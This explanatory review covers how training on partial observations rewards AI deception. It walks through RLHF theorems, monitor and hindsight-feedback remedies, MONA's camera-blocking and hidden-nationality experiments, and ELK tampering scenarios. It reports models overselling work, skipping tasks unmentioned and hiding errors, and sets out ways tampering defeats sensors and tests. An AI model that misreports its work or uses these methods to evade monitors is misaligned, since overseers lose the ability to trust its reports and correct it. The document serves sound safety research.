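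The owner always gives a skipped job the same rating as a quiet success. Skipping still earns better ratings on average because it reliably produces a silent log, whereas an honest attempt sometimes fails visibly.

In another example from the paper, evaluators can't fix this problem because no rule for choosing between observations makes training single out the best action. An agent has three actions. One always leads to a recognizable result, and another always leads to a mediocre one. The best action usually leads to an excellent result that looks just like the mediocre one, but occasionally leads to the recognizable one. If evaluators prefer the look shared by the mediocre and excellent results, training picks the mediocre action, which produces that look every time. If they prefer the recognizable result, training picks the action that always leads to it.

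Suppose instead that guarding the diamond in the SmartVault never fails, that a safe diamond is worth 1 and a stolen one 0, and that an owner who sees a diamond on camera is certain it is there. Guarding the diamond and stealing it behind a perfect simulation then both have a J_obs of 1, so training on J_obs would favor neither. Theorem 4.5 does not apply, because it requires the truly best policy to have less than the maximum J_obs. The theft is neither deceptive inflation, since it looks no better than guarding, nor overjustification, since the owner underestimates neither policy. The paper's appendix restates the theorem without that requirement, and this tie is a counterexample to the restatement.

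The theorem therefore supports a narrower worry than the boxed vault might suggest. It shows that a system can have an incentive to look better than it is, but not an incentive to abandon honest work that already earns the best possible record every time. An agent that has just installed CUDA successfully gains nothing by faking the installation. As in Christiano's point about guards who sometimes lose the diamond, the incentive appears when honest work can't match the record that a fake produces.

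The model also doesn't distinguish harms that are detected late from harms that can never be detected, so the theorem applies to both. The owner will discover that CUDA is missing as soon as a program needs it, but by then the evaluators have finished their comparisons and training has already rewarded the log that hid the error. Collecting the comparisons later would change what the evaluators observe, and therefore the result.

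### What no comparison can reveal

Part of the trouble is that the algorithm is built on the false assumption that evaluators see everything. Lang and colleagues ask how much of G the algorithm could recover if the developers dropped this assumption and gave it exactly what evaluators believe after each log.

What remains unknown is the ambiguity, the set of all changes to G that would leave every human choice the same. By Theorem 5.2, such a change must meet two conditions, apart from a constant added to every sequence. Its average under the evaluator's belief must be zero for every possible observation, and it must come from assigning a reward to each state and adding the rewards up along the sequence. In the paper's notation the ambiguity is ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B is the set of changes that meet the first condition and im Γ the set that meet the second. If only the zero change meets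 both, the choices determine G up to a constant.

The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had set the computer to discard errors. Suppose an owner who sees a success thinks there is a 25% chance that the agent had done so. Adding 30 to the value of succeeding with errors discarded and subtracting 10 from the value of succeeding with errors shown changes the owner's rating of the log by 0.25 × 30 − 0.75 × 10 = 0, so the owner's choices stay the same. But the best policy changes. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, hiding errors would now be worth 18 and logging them −1.5. Even an algorithm given the owner's exact beliefs would have no evidence against these altered values, and if it adopted them, it would train the agent to hide errors.

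In the NumPy example, the ambiguity disappears even though two outcomes still share a log. The states an agent passes through when it skips NumPy also occur in sequences with logs that no other sequence produces, so other comparisons determine the value of skipping. Suppose the owner rates the silent log 4.5 above that value and believes it means a quiet success 90% of the time. A quiet success must then be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5 more than skipping. This works only if the owner gives a quiet success a nonzero probability. Otherwise, the silent log would get the same rating as skipping, and we could not infer the value of a quiet success from the owner's choices.

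Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method on four versions of the two examples in which ordinary RLHF had failed. It found the truly best policy in three of them, but in the fourth, a CUDA case, the agent still hid its errors. One of the successes was also a CUDA case with ambiguity remaining, and they attributed it to luck. They prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes about G. If ambiguity remains, a value function that fits all the feedback can lead to a policy even worse than one that maximizes J_obs.

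A forever-undetectable harm is most troubling when evaluators assign it zero probability. Suppose no observation ever makes them suspect that a perfect double has replaced someone. Their choices would then be the same even if the replacement were a thousand times worse, or a benefit. The algorithm can learn from their comparisons that a replacement is bad only if something else connects its value to harms that people do recognize.

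### Learning from harms that people recognize

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop such a connection. They assume that people judge by features such as "the code is valid" or "the code has a security vulnerability", because they think it unrealistic that people form beliefs about entire sequences of states. The value of an outcome is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the person likes or dislikes it. The evaluator's score is the same sum, taken over the features the evaluator believes are present.

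In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator scores several pieces of code and misses the only vulnerability among them. A value function that rewards vulnerabilities then fits the scores perfectly. Adding one more piece of code, with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice, removes the ambiguity. Suppose the evaluator gives 4 to valid code that seems clean and −6 to similar code with a visible vulnerability. The vulnerability must then count for −10. If the code that scored 4 had the unnoticed vulnerability, its true value is −6, and the algorithm can compute this even though the evaluator never corrects the mistake.

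In general, the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible outcome are a weighted combination of the features that evaluators believe they see in the observations. For this to hold, evaluators must sometimes believe each bad feature is present, but they don't have to notice it every time it occurs.

It also makes the case of the secret double less hopeless than it first appears. Lang and Forré allow the observations to include simulated situations that developers present for people to evaluate. An evaluator who reads a full account of a woman's murder and replacement by a copy believes that the harm is present and can score it. People can therefore teach a system that such a replacement is terrible without ever detecting a real one.

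Applying the lesson is harder, because giving the faulty code its true value of −6 requires something to recognize the vulnerability that the evaluator missed. Both papers assume that the learned value function has access to what really happened. In practice, Lang and Forré would get this information from the internal representations of a capable AI model. They suggest training a scoring component on the model's representation of what the evaluator saw, then applying it to the model's representation of what really happened. If the evaluator lacks skill as well as information, the first representation must also reproduce the evaluator's blind spots. To do this, they suggest prompting the model to think like a typical evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They describe all of these proposals as preliminary.

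The method therefore depends on access to what the model knows, which research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) tries to provide. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) identifies a related obstacle, proving that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest.

### Adding a monitor that reads the full record

A more direct remedy is to have a second AI system inspect the agent's work. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the earlier theorem, written as an inequality. A worse policy can look best only if the error in its favour exceeds the error in favour of the truly best policy by at least the true value it loses. In the CUDA table, hiding errors loses 0.5 in true value, but the owner overestimates its value by 1.5 and judges honest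 logging correctly.

Li and colleagues propose that a monitor read the complete record of the agent's actions and write a critique, which a fixed verifier then checks against the record. If the verifier confirms deception, the monitor is rewarded and the agent is penalised. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is honest if the expected penalty for each deceptive policy exceeds its extra error compared with the best honest policy. In an equilibrium, the monitor's critiques earn the highest possible reward from the verifier, and the agent can't do better by changing its behaviour. The guarantee still holds with an imperfect verifier if its mistakes are small enough that correct critiques still rank above wrong ones and the penalties still outweigh the gains.

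In the installer example with p = 0.5, the agent hides a failure in half of its runs. If the monitor catches every hidden failure, a penalty above 3 for each one satisfies the theorem's condition, because the average penalty per run is then above 1.5. This is stricter than necessary here, since hiding appears to score only 1 point higher than logging, and any penalty above 2 would make logging the higher-scoring policy.

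Li and colleagues tested a practical version with small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters) on role-playing, web search and online shopping tasks. It beat the strongest competing method by 26.0% at reducing deception in the role-playing task, and by up to 39.8% at completing the other tasks without deception. The gains persisted when the monitor was notably less capable than the agent. These results are encouraging for deception that leaves evidence in the record, such as a command that discards errors. However, the proof assumes that the record includes every state of the world, while a real transcript contains only the agent's actions and what its tools report. If theft and honest guarding produced the same transcript, the monitor could not tell them apart any better than the original evaluator could.

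Monitoring may also fail to keep up as agents improve. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) assumes that the share of an agent's work that evaluation effectively covers never increases with the agent's capability. The reasoning is that more capable agents produce longer and more complicated work, while the evaluation signal stays the same size. This could happen even if the agent never tries to avoid scrutiny. But the assumption depends on evaluation staying fixed, and developers who use better models as monitors are trying to improve it.

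### Overselling on tasks that are hard to check

Deployed models sometimes behave like the installer. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* recounts one researcher's experience, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, two earlier models from Anthropic. The models often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and said they had finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks whose results a program can't easily check.

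When the researcher asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. These were typically the harder parts, where it was more likely to make a mistake. Its reports tended to contain long lists of completed work, sometimes with check marks. The researcher tentatively guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for leaving out work that might visibly fail and for not mentioning the omission. This closely resembles the NumPy example, since an agent that skips the risky step never shows an error.

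Reviews by a second copy of the model helped, but not reliably. Reviewers believed some write-ups that claimed achievements the model hadn't made, occasionally even when they had been told exactly what kind of cheating to look for. A reviewer's rating could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better (in the theorem's terms, they had a lower J but a higher J_obs).

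The omissions were easy to detect. When the researcher asked whether the model had followed all its instructions, it typically answered right away that it hadn't. The researcher had not seen these models tell clear and obviously intentional lies, and doubted that they were pursuing coherent goals of their own. It seemed more likely that they had learned a mixture of habits that scored well in training.

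This is one person's account of unusually demanding use, in which agents often worked for long periods without supervision. It can't establish that partial observation in training caused the behaviour, because limited ability can also leave a task unfinished. Others told the researcher that overselling was less of a problem in OpenAI's Codex. Redwood Research gives about a 70% chance that the problem will shrink greatly within a year on tasks of comparable relative difficulty, and about a 45% chance that it will almost vanish. It expects similar behaviour to persist where human experts often disagree and checking an answer may be almost as hard as producing one.

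## The shopping assistant: does judging later close the gap?

The owner in the installer example would have rated the silent log differently after trying to run a program that needs CUDA. A natural remedy for such harms is to collect the ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) tested a version of this remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which an evaluator sees a simulated outcome of the AI's advice before rating that advice.

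### Selling the wrong television

In the main task, a customer asks an online shop's chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a list of their prices and features, which the customer can't see. The customer has one requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television, and wants the cheapest product that meets it. Two other tasks follow the same pattern with restaurants and online courses.

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, as shopping assistants. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy, and judged which shop had served it better. It gave this verdict either right after the decision (immediate feedback) or after learning whether the product it had bought met its requirement (hindsight feedback).

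The experiments used two training methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and direct preference optimization (DPO). PPO trains a reward model on the customer's verdicts, then has the assistant write new answers and shifts it toward those the reward model scores highly. DPO uses a fixed set of verdicts to make the preferred conversations more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

The shopping results for Llama-2-7b follow. Satisfaction is the customer's average rating on a normalized scale, and true utility measures how well the outcome served the customer.

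| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

When the assistant was trained on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but badly served. In one conversation, two televisions had 8K resolution and cost $1,860 and $1,438, while a third cost $1,010 and had no stated resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 set was the cheapest with 8K, and the customer bought it. The assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

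The damage spread beyond shopping. On a test of made-up answers to general questions, Llama-3-8b scored 0.57 before either kind of training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training with hindsight. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that further tests of the models trained on immediate feedback showed a systematic shift toward indifference to the truth.

### What 200 shoppers thought before and after

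Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two assistants, both trained from Llama-3-8b with DPO. One assistant was trained on immediate feedback and the other with hindsight, and ten people used each assistant in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

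| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were nearly equal, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The ratings clearly differed only after buyers learned what they had bought. This is good evidence that later ratings help when buyers soon learn the full truth. But the study took about five minutes, the purchases were imaginary, and the experimenters told every buyer the truth about the requirement. Real customers may not notice for months, or ever, that a television lacks a feature.

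The method can fail when the customer learns only part of the truth in hindsight. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the assistant trained with hindsight said that only the $950 model did. The customer bought that model, and its racks were adjustable. The feedback included no information about the dishwashers the customer had not bought, so the needless $180 could not lower the rating. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback may still encourage an assistant to conceal prices.

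### Why experience is harder to influence than expectation

A rating given at the end of a sales conversation partly reflects what the customer expects to happen next, and the assistant can raise that expectation just by talking. Once the customer has unpacked the television, the rating reflects experience instead, and nothing the assistant said earlier can change the screen's resolution.

Liang and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let the reward at each time step lie between r_min and r_max, and let a reward t steps in the future count γ^t times as much as one now, where γ is below 1. Suppose the evaluator waits N steps and compares two ways of behaving by the rewards received so far. The measured difference can then be wrong by at most

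γ^(N+1) (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

which is the most that the unseen remainder could contribute. With monthly steps, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 with no waiting, about 2.5 after a year and about 0.2 after three years. If evaluators choose between outcomes by the same S-shaped rule that Lang and colleagues used for the installer, their choices therefore come as close as desired to those of someone who could see the whole future.

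At γ = 0.9 per month, a loss five years away counts for about 1/556 of the same loss today. The bound shrinks quickly partly because this discounting gives distant harms almost no weight. The bound also covers only what happens after the rating. The proof cuts off the sum of rewards after N steps and assumes that the evaluator values everything before the cutoff correctly. If a customer overpays in the first minute and never learns it, waiting longer to collect the rating doesn't correct the error.

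Liang and colleagues also claim that hindsight works when the outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. Their experiments partly support this. When Llama-2-7b itself simulated the outcomes for PPO, true utility was 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the much larger model did. A simulation saves months of waiting, and a more capable AI should produce better ones. However, the simulator must not be learning to produce outcomes that the evaluator will rate highly, and it must show the facts that matter. A simulation of next month's camera footage from the SmartVault would still show a diamond if the predictor expected the camera to stay fooled.

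### When does misleading stop paying?

Some made-up numbers show the effect of waiting. Suppose a misleading act adds 1 point to the score, and discovery before scoring subtracts 5. If the probability of discovery by then is q, the expected gain is 1 − 5q, which is positive when q is below 20% and negative when it is above.

Now suppose people have a 5% chance each month of discovering the act if they haven't already. After t months, q = 1 − 0.95^t.

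| Wait before scoring | Chance of discovery | Expected gain, late-detected harm | Expected gain, forever-undetectable harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 month | 5% | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 months | 19% | 0.07 | 1 |
| 5 months | 23% | −0.13 | 1 |
| 12 months | 46% | −1.30 | 1 |

Waiting five months is enough for the late-detected harm, but no wait helps with the forever-undetectable harm, because q stays at zero. A bigger penalty doesn't help either, since a penalty C deters only if qC is greater than 1. Li and colleagues proved a condition of the same form for their monitor.

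Harms that people discover only some of the time fall between these cases. If only 15% of misleading acts would ever be discovered, q can't rise above 0.15, and a penalty of 5 leaves an expected gain of at least 0.25 however long the evaluators wait. A larger penalty does help here, since any penalty above 6.7 removes the expected gain if the evaluators wait long enough.

The chance of discovery also varies between customers. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else. Those users rated without hindsight, but the same targeting could make hindsight ratings less effective. Suppose 2% of a shop's customers never check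 what they bought, while the rest discover a lie half the time. Lying to everyone loses 1.45 points per customer on average. But if the assistant can recognize the customers who never check, lying only to them gains 1 point each time.

### Concealment has to last only until the score

The customer would discover the assistant's lie about the television the first evening they played an 8K film, and the assistant did nothing to prevent that. Training on immediate feedback still rewarded the lie, because the customer gave the rating before discovering it. The discovery can affect training only if someone feeds it back into a later round.

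This makes the class of harms that training can reward much larger than the class of forever-undetectable harms. Let H(T) be the set of harms that people have not discovered by time T. As T grows, harms leave the set and none enter it. A score given at time T doesn't penalize any harm in H(T), but a harm is forever-undetectable only if it is in H(T) for every T. With the 5% monthly chance of discovery, a score given after one month would miss 95% of the harms, one given after a year would miss 54%, and one given after ten years would miss 0.2%. None of these harms is forever-undetectable, because people would eventually discover every one of them.

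Harms that only need to stay hidden briefly are also easier to produce. A permanently boxed SmartVault must survive every later check, but some fakes only have to last until Friday's inspection, and the television lie took one sentence. Even if permanent illusions are out of reach, training may still reward many deceptions, and people may discover some of them only after they have lost the power to respond.

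Waiting shrinks H(T), but it also changes which deceptions survive. If one lie has a 30% chance of discovery before scoring and another has 10%, their expected gains are −0.5 and 0.5, so training discourages the first and encourages the second. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares training against a weak monitor to breeding bacteria that resist an antibiotic. Waiting longer is like using a stronger antibiotic, in that the deceptions that still earn points tend to be better hidden.

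### When later scores reward longer schemes

Farquhar and colleagues criticize hindsight feedback directly. They distinguish tricks that a system completes in a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear, from tricks made up of several steps that work only together. They accept that hindsight can address single-step tricks. But they worry that scoring actions by their consequences also rewards a system for influencing those consequences, including whatever the evaluators will later look at.

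The researchers demonstrate the danger in a small grid world. An agent is supposed to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 point for each block and loses 0.01 for each move, so a second block offsets up to 100 extra moves. If the agent first pushes a block in front of the camera, it can get both blocks into the hole and collect the reward twice. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, so an agent that optimizes only the next step has no reason to do it. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the researchers lengthened the stretch of future rewards it optimized.

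A second experiment comes closer to hindsight simulation. A language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. When the researchers changed a Welsh applicant to an English one and nothing else, the summary described the same finances more doubtfully. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalize.

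*MONA* addresses this by rewarding each step only for how useful an overseer expects it to be, without letting the overseer see what it leads to. The model stopped using nationality when trained this way. The researchers then ran a fixed copy of the decision-maker on each summary and rewarded the summary based on the resulting decision, and the hidden signals came back. Seeing the consequences didn't help because they were good by the measure being used.

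The two sets of results are compatible. In the shop, the customer learns a fact that the assistant can't alter, and learns it only after the conversation has ended. In the loan task, the later score leaves out what people cared about, and in the grid world the agent can interfere with the camera. Later scoring is safest when the later observation is relevant and the system can't affect it. The shopping experiments don't test cases where either condition fails.

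Judging in advance also has drawbacks. Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method doesn't prevent flattery and that the system still has a reason to make its plans sound better than they are. The method also misses good strategies that no overseer would foresee, and they don't recommend it for current systems. Still, advance judgment can catch some harms that later judgment would approve. In the report that introduced the SmartVault, Christiano and colleagues describe an advertisement that leaves people obsessed with paperclips. Someone who sees that future in advance can reject it, even though the people living in it would rate the advertisement highly.

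### How long developers wait in practice

Most training still uses immediate ratings of individual responses, according to *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026). Some newer methods use slightly later evidence, such as the one in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), which learns from the user's next message. If the user complains that the assistant ignored an instruction, the method compares the original reply with what the model would have written had it known of the complaint, then discourages the words in the original that the complaint makes less likely. This catches mistakes that the user notices within one turn, but it would miss the television.

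Simulation can look much further ahead without delaying training. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) reports that a method that projects long-term consequences before scoring won an average of over 70% of comparisons against the strongest alternative on several safety benchmarks. But the method can only penalize consequences that its simulator predicts, and slow harms to people are hard to simulate because so little data exists on them. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) calls for new datasets that track how people's preferences change over longer periods.

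Collecting such data is difficult. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, in which early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. Rating a single answer would not have revealed this loss, which took months to appear. Diary studies and panels that follow people for that long are hard to scale up. Even when researchers find a harm, they struggle to trace it to a particular model behaviour, because so much else happens to people in a year. In terms of the discovery example, people may notice the damage while the behaviour that caused it still has almost no chance of losing points.

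Recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos people see online, offer a precedent. Platforms that had optimized for clicks later switched to longer-term measures, but Denton and colleagues note that these were mostly retention and continued engagement. Someone addicted to an app scores well on both, even if the platform waits a year to measure them.

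## Objects and people replaced by perfect copies: what could reveal the swap?

Waiting a year to score an outcome helps only if something during that year could reveal the harm. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes a room where almost nothing would reveal it. An AI system has secretly built many tiny machines, which take apart the objects in the room and replace them with fakes that look the same from the outside. When someone breaks an egg, the machines produce the sound of a cracking shell and quickly make a yolk. Good enough machines could reproduce the result of almost any experiment.

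The centre claims only that such a room is possible and doesn't estimate how likely it is. The room is a problem only if overseers can find nothing suspicious about the actions that build the machines. Building them takes material, energy and time, and ordinary sensors still record what happens until the machines are in place. So even if no test could reveal the swap in the finished room, people could have had many chances to discover the machines during construction.

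A complete fake of the egg would have to pass every test people might try. A cook expects the yolk to set in the pan, and a farmer might incubate the egg and wait for a chick. With each test the machines pass, the fake becomes more like an egg, and a fake that passed them all would be as good as a real one. A reader of the Alignment Research Center's post asked whether a result that people can never tell from the real thing is worse at all, provided the tampering hasn't damaged their sanity. It may not be worse for eggs and chairs, but it is for people, because the original person still loses the rest of her life.

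### Held-out sensors

One remedy is to add sensors whose readings the predictor isn't trained to predict. The SmartVault's predictor learns to predict the main camera, and the owner also installs a seismograph and a hidden microphone. People check the extra readings before they label what happened in the training cases, so they sometimes notice tampering that the camera missed.

The Alignment Research Center worries that training would then produce a better human simulator. The reporter would predict the readings of every sensor and work out what a person would conclude from all of them, rather than from the camera alone. This might take little extra computation. The system could detect the microphone, or predict from records of the owner's past behavior where the owner would put one. If it is unclear whether a sensor exists, the system can predict what the sensor would record and treat the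 result as something a person will see.

The proposal's author replied in the comments that developers control what data the system gets. A system that learns only from data collected before the microphone was installed is unlikely to account for that particular microphone, and developers can also leave out records of their own past actions. The author also suggested training a scorer to give the microphone's recording more weight than any other evidence about events near it. When the scorer rates plans, developers give it a fixed recording in which nothing happens. Fooling the microphone therefore can't raise a plan's score, because the scorer gets the same recording whatever the plan does.

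This setup removes the reward for fooling the microphone, but it also removes any penalty for a theft that only the microphone would catch. The owner learns about the theft afterward, from the real recording. If the developers discard every vault that the microphone catches and train new ones until it catches none, they select for vaults that fool it. Held-out sensors are therefore most useful as an occasional check, and they become less useful each time developers act on the results.

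They also work better against some fakes than others. A vault that only doctors the camera feed has to be designed with the microphone in mind to fool it. The machines that fake the egg don't, because they make a real sound in the room that any microphone would pick up.

### Sensors that nobody built

Overseers could consult far more sensors if they didn't have to build them all. Developers could install real sensors in randomly chosen places and train a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description. Overseers could then ask the model for the readings of many sensors that don't exist, such as a camera inside the wall, and look for signs of tampering.

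In training, however, every description matches a sensor that someone installed. A model with accurate information about the world might learn to predict what will appear in the dataset, given that someone typed this description into it. If that information shows that no such sensor exists, the model may infer only that something odd has happened to the dataset. To give the intended answer, it would have to predict what the sensor would show if it existed, and training never required predictions about situations contrary to fact. The Alignment Research Center adds that even this prediction may be useless. If the system looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, it would have found this one too, so the correct prediction may be the tampered reading.

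The proposal's author thought that edited training data could fix both problems. In one suggested exercise, a robot arm damages a microphone so that it no longer picks up footsteps. The developers replace it with an identical new one, have someone walk past, and splice the recordings together. The result seems to come from a single microphone that gives a special warning signal during the attack and then works normally. A model that expects a damaged microphone to stay damaged would fit this recording badly, so training would discourage that expectation.

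Another exercise teaches the model about an imaginary sensor that can see through objects. Someone shuffles a deck, shows the nine of hearts to a camera and places it face down on top. The developers then record the sensor's reading as "the top card is the nine of hearts". The author argued that the model could treat the question as a thought experiment, like working out where light would land if it passed through a pinhole at a given point, without having to believe the sensor exists.

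A reply under the post objected that such training may only teach the model to predict how the developers produced the readings. In the card exercise, the developers know the answer because they watched someone put the card down. If a magician had switched the card without their noticing, they would still have written "nine of hearts", and a model that copied their method would make the same mistake. According to the reply, asking what an ideal sensor would show seems to have the same problems as asking what is really going on.

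### Experiments after the swap

Overseers can also investigate after the system has acted. They could ask another AI to design an experiment that would show they have misunderstood the situation. For example, the AI might explain to the owner how to build an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty.

In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, Ramana Kumar suggested rewarding an AI for finding an experiment that a person understands but whose result the person confidently predicts wrongly. Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report, replied that a sufficiently knowledgeable AI could always find such an experiment. It might know that a certain mixture of 1,000 chemicals produces self-replicating clumps of protein, while a person would expect the mixture to do nothing. That result would reveal nothing about the diamond in the report's SmartVault example. If developers allowed only experiments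 that people understand well, those experiments might not expose some kinds of tampering. Xu's example was a person replaced by a copy that makes subtly different moral judgments, for reasons that people don't understand.

Kumar doubted that such tampering exists. He thought that beliefs about the world must affect what people expect to experience, so some experience should be able to correct someone who is confused about a plain matter. This principle is reasonable for ordinary sensor faults, but applying it to a perfect copy assumes that some experience could reveal the swap, which would mean the copy isn't perfect.

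The experiment itself can also fail, because the AI may have tampered with the instruments that record the result or with whatever carries out the instructions. It could even have killed the experimenter and put something else in charge. Overseers might try to prevent this by using the same sensors and motors that the AI relies on, so that sabotaging them would also handicap the AI. However, the Alignment Research Center points out that by then the AI may have built other tools or copies of itself. It could also hide the information it needs in the fine detail of a video that looks harmless to people.

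The AI that designs the experiment might fabricate the evidence. Its instructions for the X-ray machine could include a step that rigs the picture. If an AI can produce alarming pictures of any room this way, an alarming picture of this room isn't evidence of a swap. Kumar conceded that his proposal didn't distinguish a system that had tricked people from one that could trick them afterwards. Limiting the AI to steps simple enough for people to check would help, but then a human experimenter would face a very capable manipulator.

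### A test that the most heavily faked room passes

Exposing an existing fake might at least take less work than creating false evidence from scratch. Overseers could then look for the shortest procedure that produces alarming evidence in each room, and treat a short one as a warning. The Alignment Research Center uses invented numbers to show how this could fail. In its example, if a system spends 10N + 100 steps tampering, undoing that work and revealing that something is wrong takes N steps. The least tampering possible, at N = 0, takes 100 steps, so creating false evidence in an untouched room takes about 100 steps. Once N exceeds about 100, exposing the tampering takes longer than that, and the test gives no warning.

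| N | Steps spent tampering | Steps to expose it | Compared with about 100 in an untouched room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 10 | Much shorter, so the room looks suspicious |
| 50 | 600 | 50 | Shorter, so the room looks suspicious |
| 100 | 1,100 | 100 | The same |
| 200 | 2,100 | 200 | Longer, so the room looks safer |

The centre gives the 1,100-step case as its example of failure, but by these numbers that case only ties with the untouched room. Above 1,100 steps, the room looks safer as the system puts more work into the fake.

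The faked room looks safer than an untouched one only if the extra tampering also prevents anyone from creating new evidence there in 100 steps. Otherwise, it looks equally safe. The test misses the fake in both cases. Overseers could also treat rooms that look unusually safe as suspicious, but a system that knew this could stop tampering at exactly N = 100.

The test can't detect every fake, but it still makes tampering take more steps. Without the test, a fake can take as few as 100 steps, while a fake that passes it takes 1,100. In the earlier worked example, honest success took 10 steps per unit of difficulty, so a 100-step fake was shorter than honest work above difficulty 10. With the test in place, faking is shorter only above difficulty 110. A system that prefers short plans would therefore stay honest on many more tasks.

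### Covert tampering without a visible twin

Overseers may not need to expose the finished fake if they can recognize the plan to create it. The commenter who argued with Christiano about the boxed vault hoped to catch it while it was half-built, when changing a few instructions would make it display nonsense. More generally, people could reject a covert plan because it closely resembles an obvious one, even if they don't understand how either works.

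The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this resemblance with a robber who raises a screen in front of a camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up entirely between two frames, so the video shows nothing unusual. The ninth and tenth attempts differ by about two thousandths of a second. A direct translator would give nearly the same answer for both, but a human simulator's answer would switch from the diamond being gone to the diamond being safe. One contest entry proposed penalizing reporters for such sudden switches.

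To apply this penalty, developers need to tell when two situations are close. They could compare the predictor's internal states, but these may not change smoothly with the world. A predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences could go from "the diamond is in the vault" to "the diamond is not in the vault" by adding one word. A truthful reporter would then have to change its answer greatly after a tiny change inside the predictor, so the penalty could favour the human simulator.

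Some covert plans may also have no close variant in which the tampering is obvious. The hash lock that Christiano described for the boxed vault is an extreme case. In the centre's version, a device cuts power to the AI's motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a hash chosen at the start. Changing action 34,279, which might otherwise have made the tampering visible, stops the motors and prevents the tampering.

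A chaotic environment could have a similar effect without any lock. If a change at step 17 affects what the system can do at step 140, a visible version of the plan may need different actions from the beginning. The covert and visible plans could then work the same way from the AI's perspective but look unrelated to a person reading the two command lists.

Plans this brittle, like the simulation box, are mostly a danger from planners, because a system that learns by trial and error gets no reward for a plan that is nearly right. Comparing a system's plans to obvious tampering is therefore more promising for systems that learn by small improvements than for planners.

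### What would make the answer correct?

All of these remedies look for evidence of a swap. Even if no evidence could ever reveal one, people need to know what would make a report of a swap true before they can say what a truthful model should answer. Under the counterfactual observation standard, the correct answer is the one people would give "if the sensors are 'working as intended'". Xu proposed this under *ARC's first technical report* to describe the right answer about the diamond.

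The standard works well for a screen in front of the camera. A camera that worked as intended would show the empty pedestal, so the correct answer is that the diamond is gone. The standard does worse when someone swaps the object for a good copy. Suppose someone removes a chair at 7:05 and replaces it with one that looks the same. At 7:06 the camera is working perfectly, but people who watch the video say the same chair is still there.

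Adding a camera that recorded the room at 7:05 to the imagined sensors fixes that mistake. But a swap carried out by tiny machines might be too small for a camera to detect, so people would have to imagine a microscope as well. If the system would have tampered with the microscope, they would have to imagine a tamper-proof one. Once the imagined sensors can detect everything that matters and can't be fooled, the standard only defines the correct answer as the one people would give if they knew the truth. That definition is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help anyone decide what the truth is.

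Kumar raised a related objection. Xu had said that a situation unambiguously does or doesn't contain a diamond, but that it may be ambiguous whether a person could detect it from any set of observations, because the diamond might be fake or tiny machines might filter what people see. Kumar thought these were the same kind of ambiguity, so one couldn't be present without the other, though he added that this might depend on what "any set of observations" includes. People can't observe the world without acting on it, so perhaps the permitted observations should include those made after disabling the filtering machines. Some observations may be impossible because nobody can carry out the necessary action.

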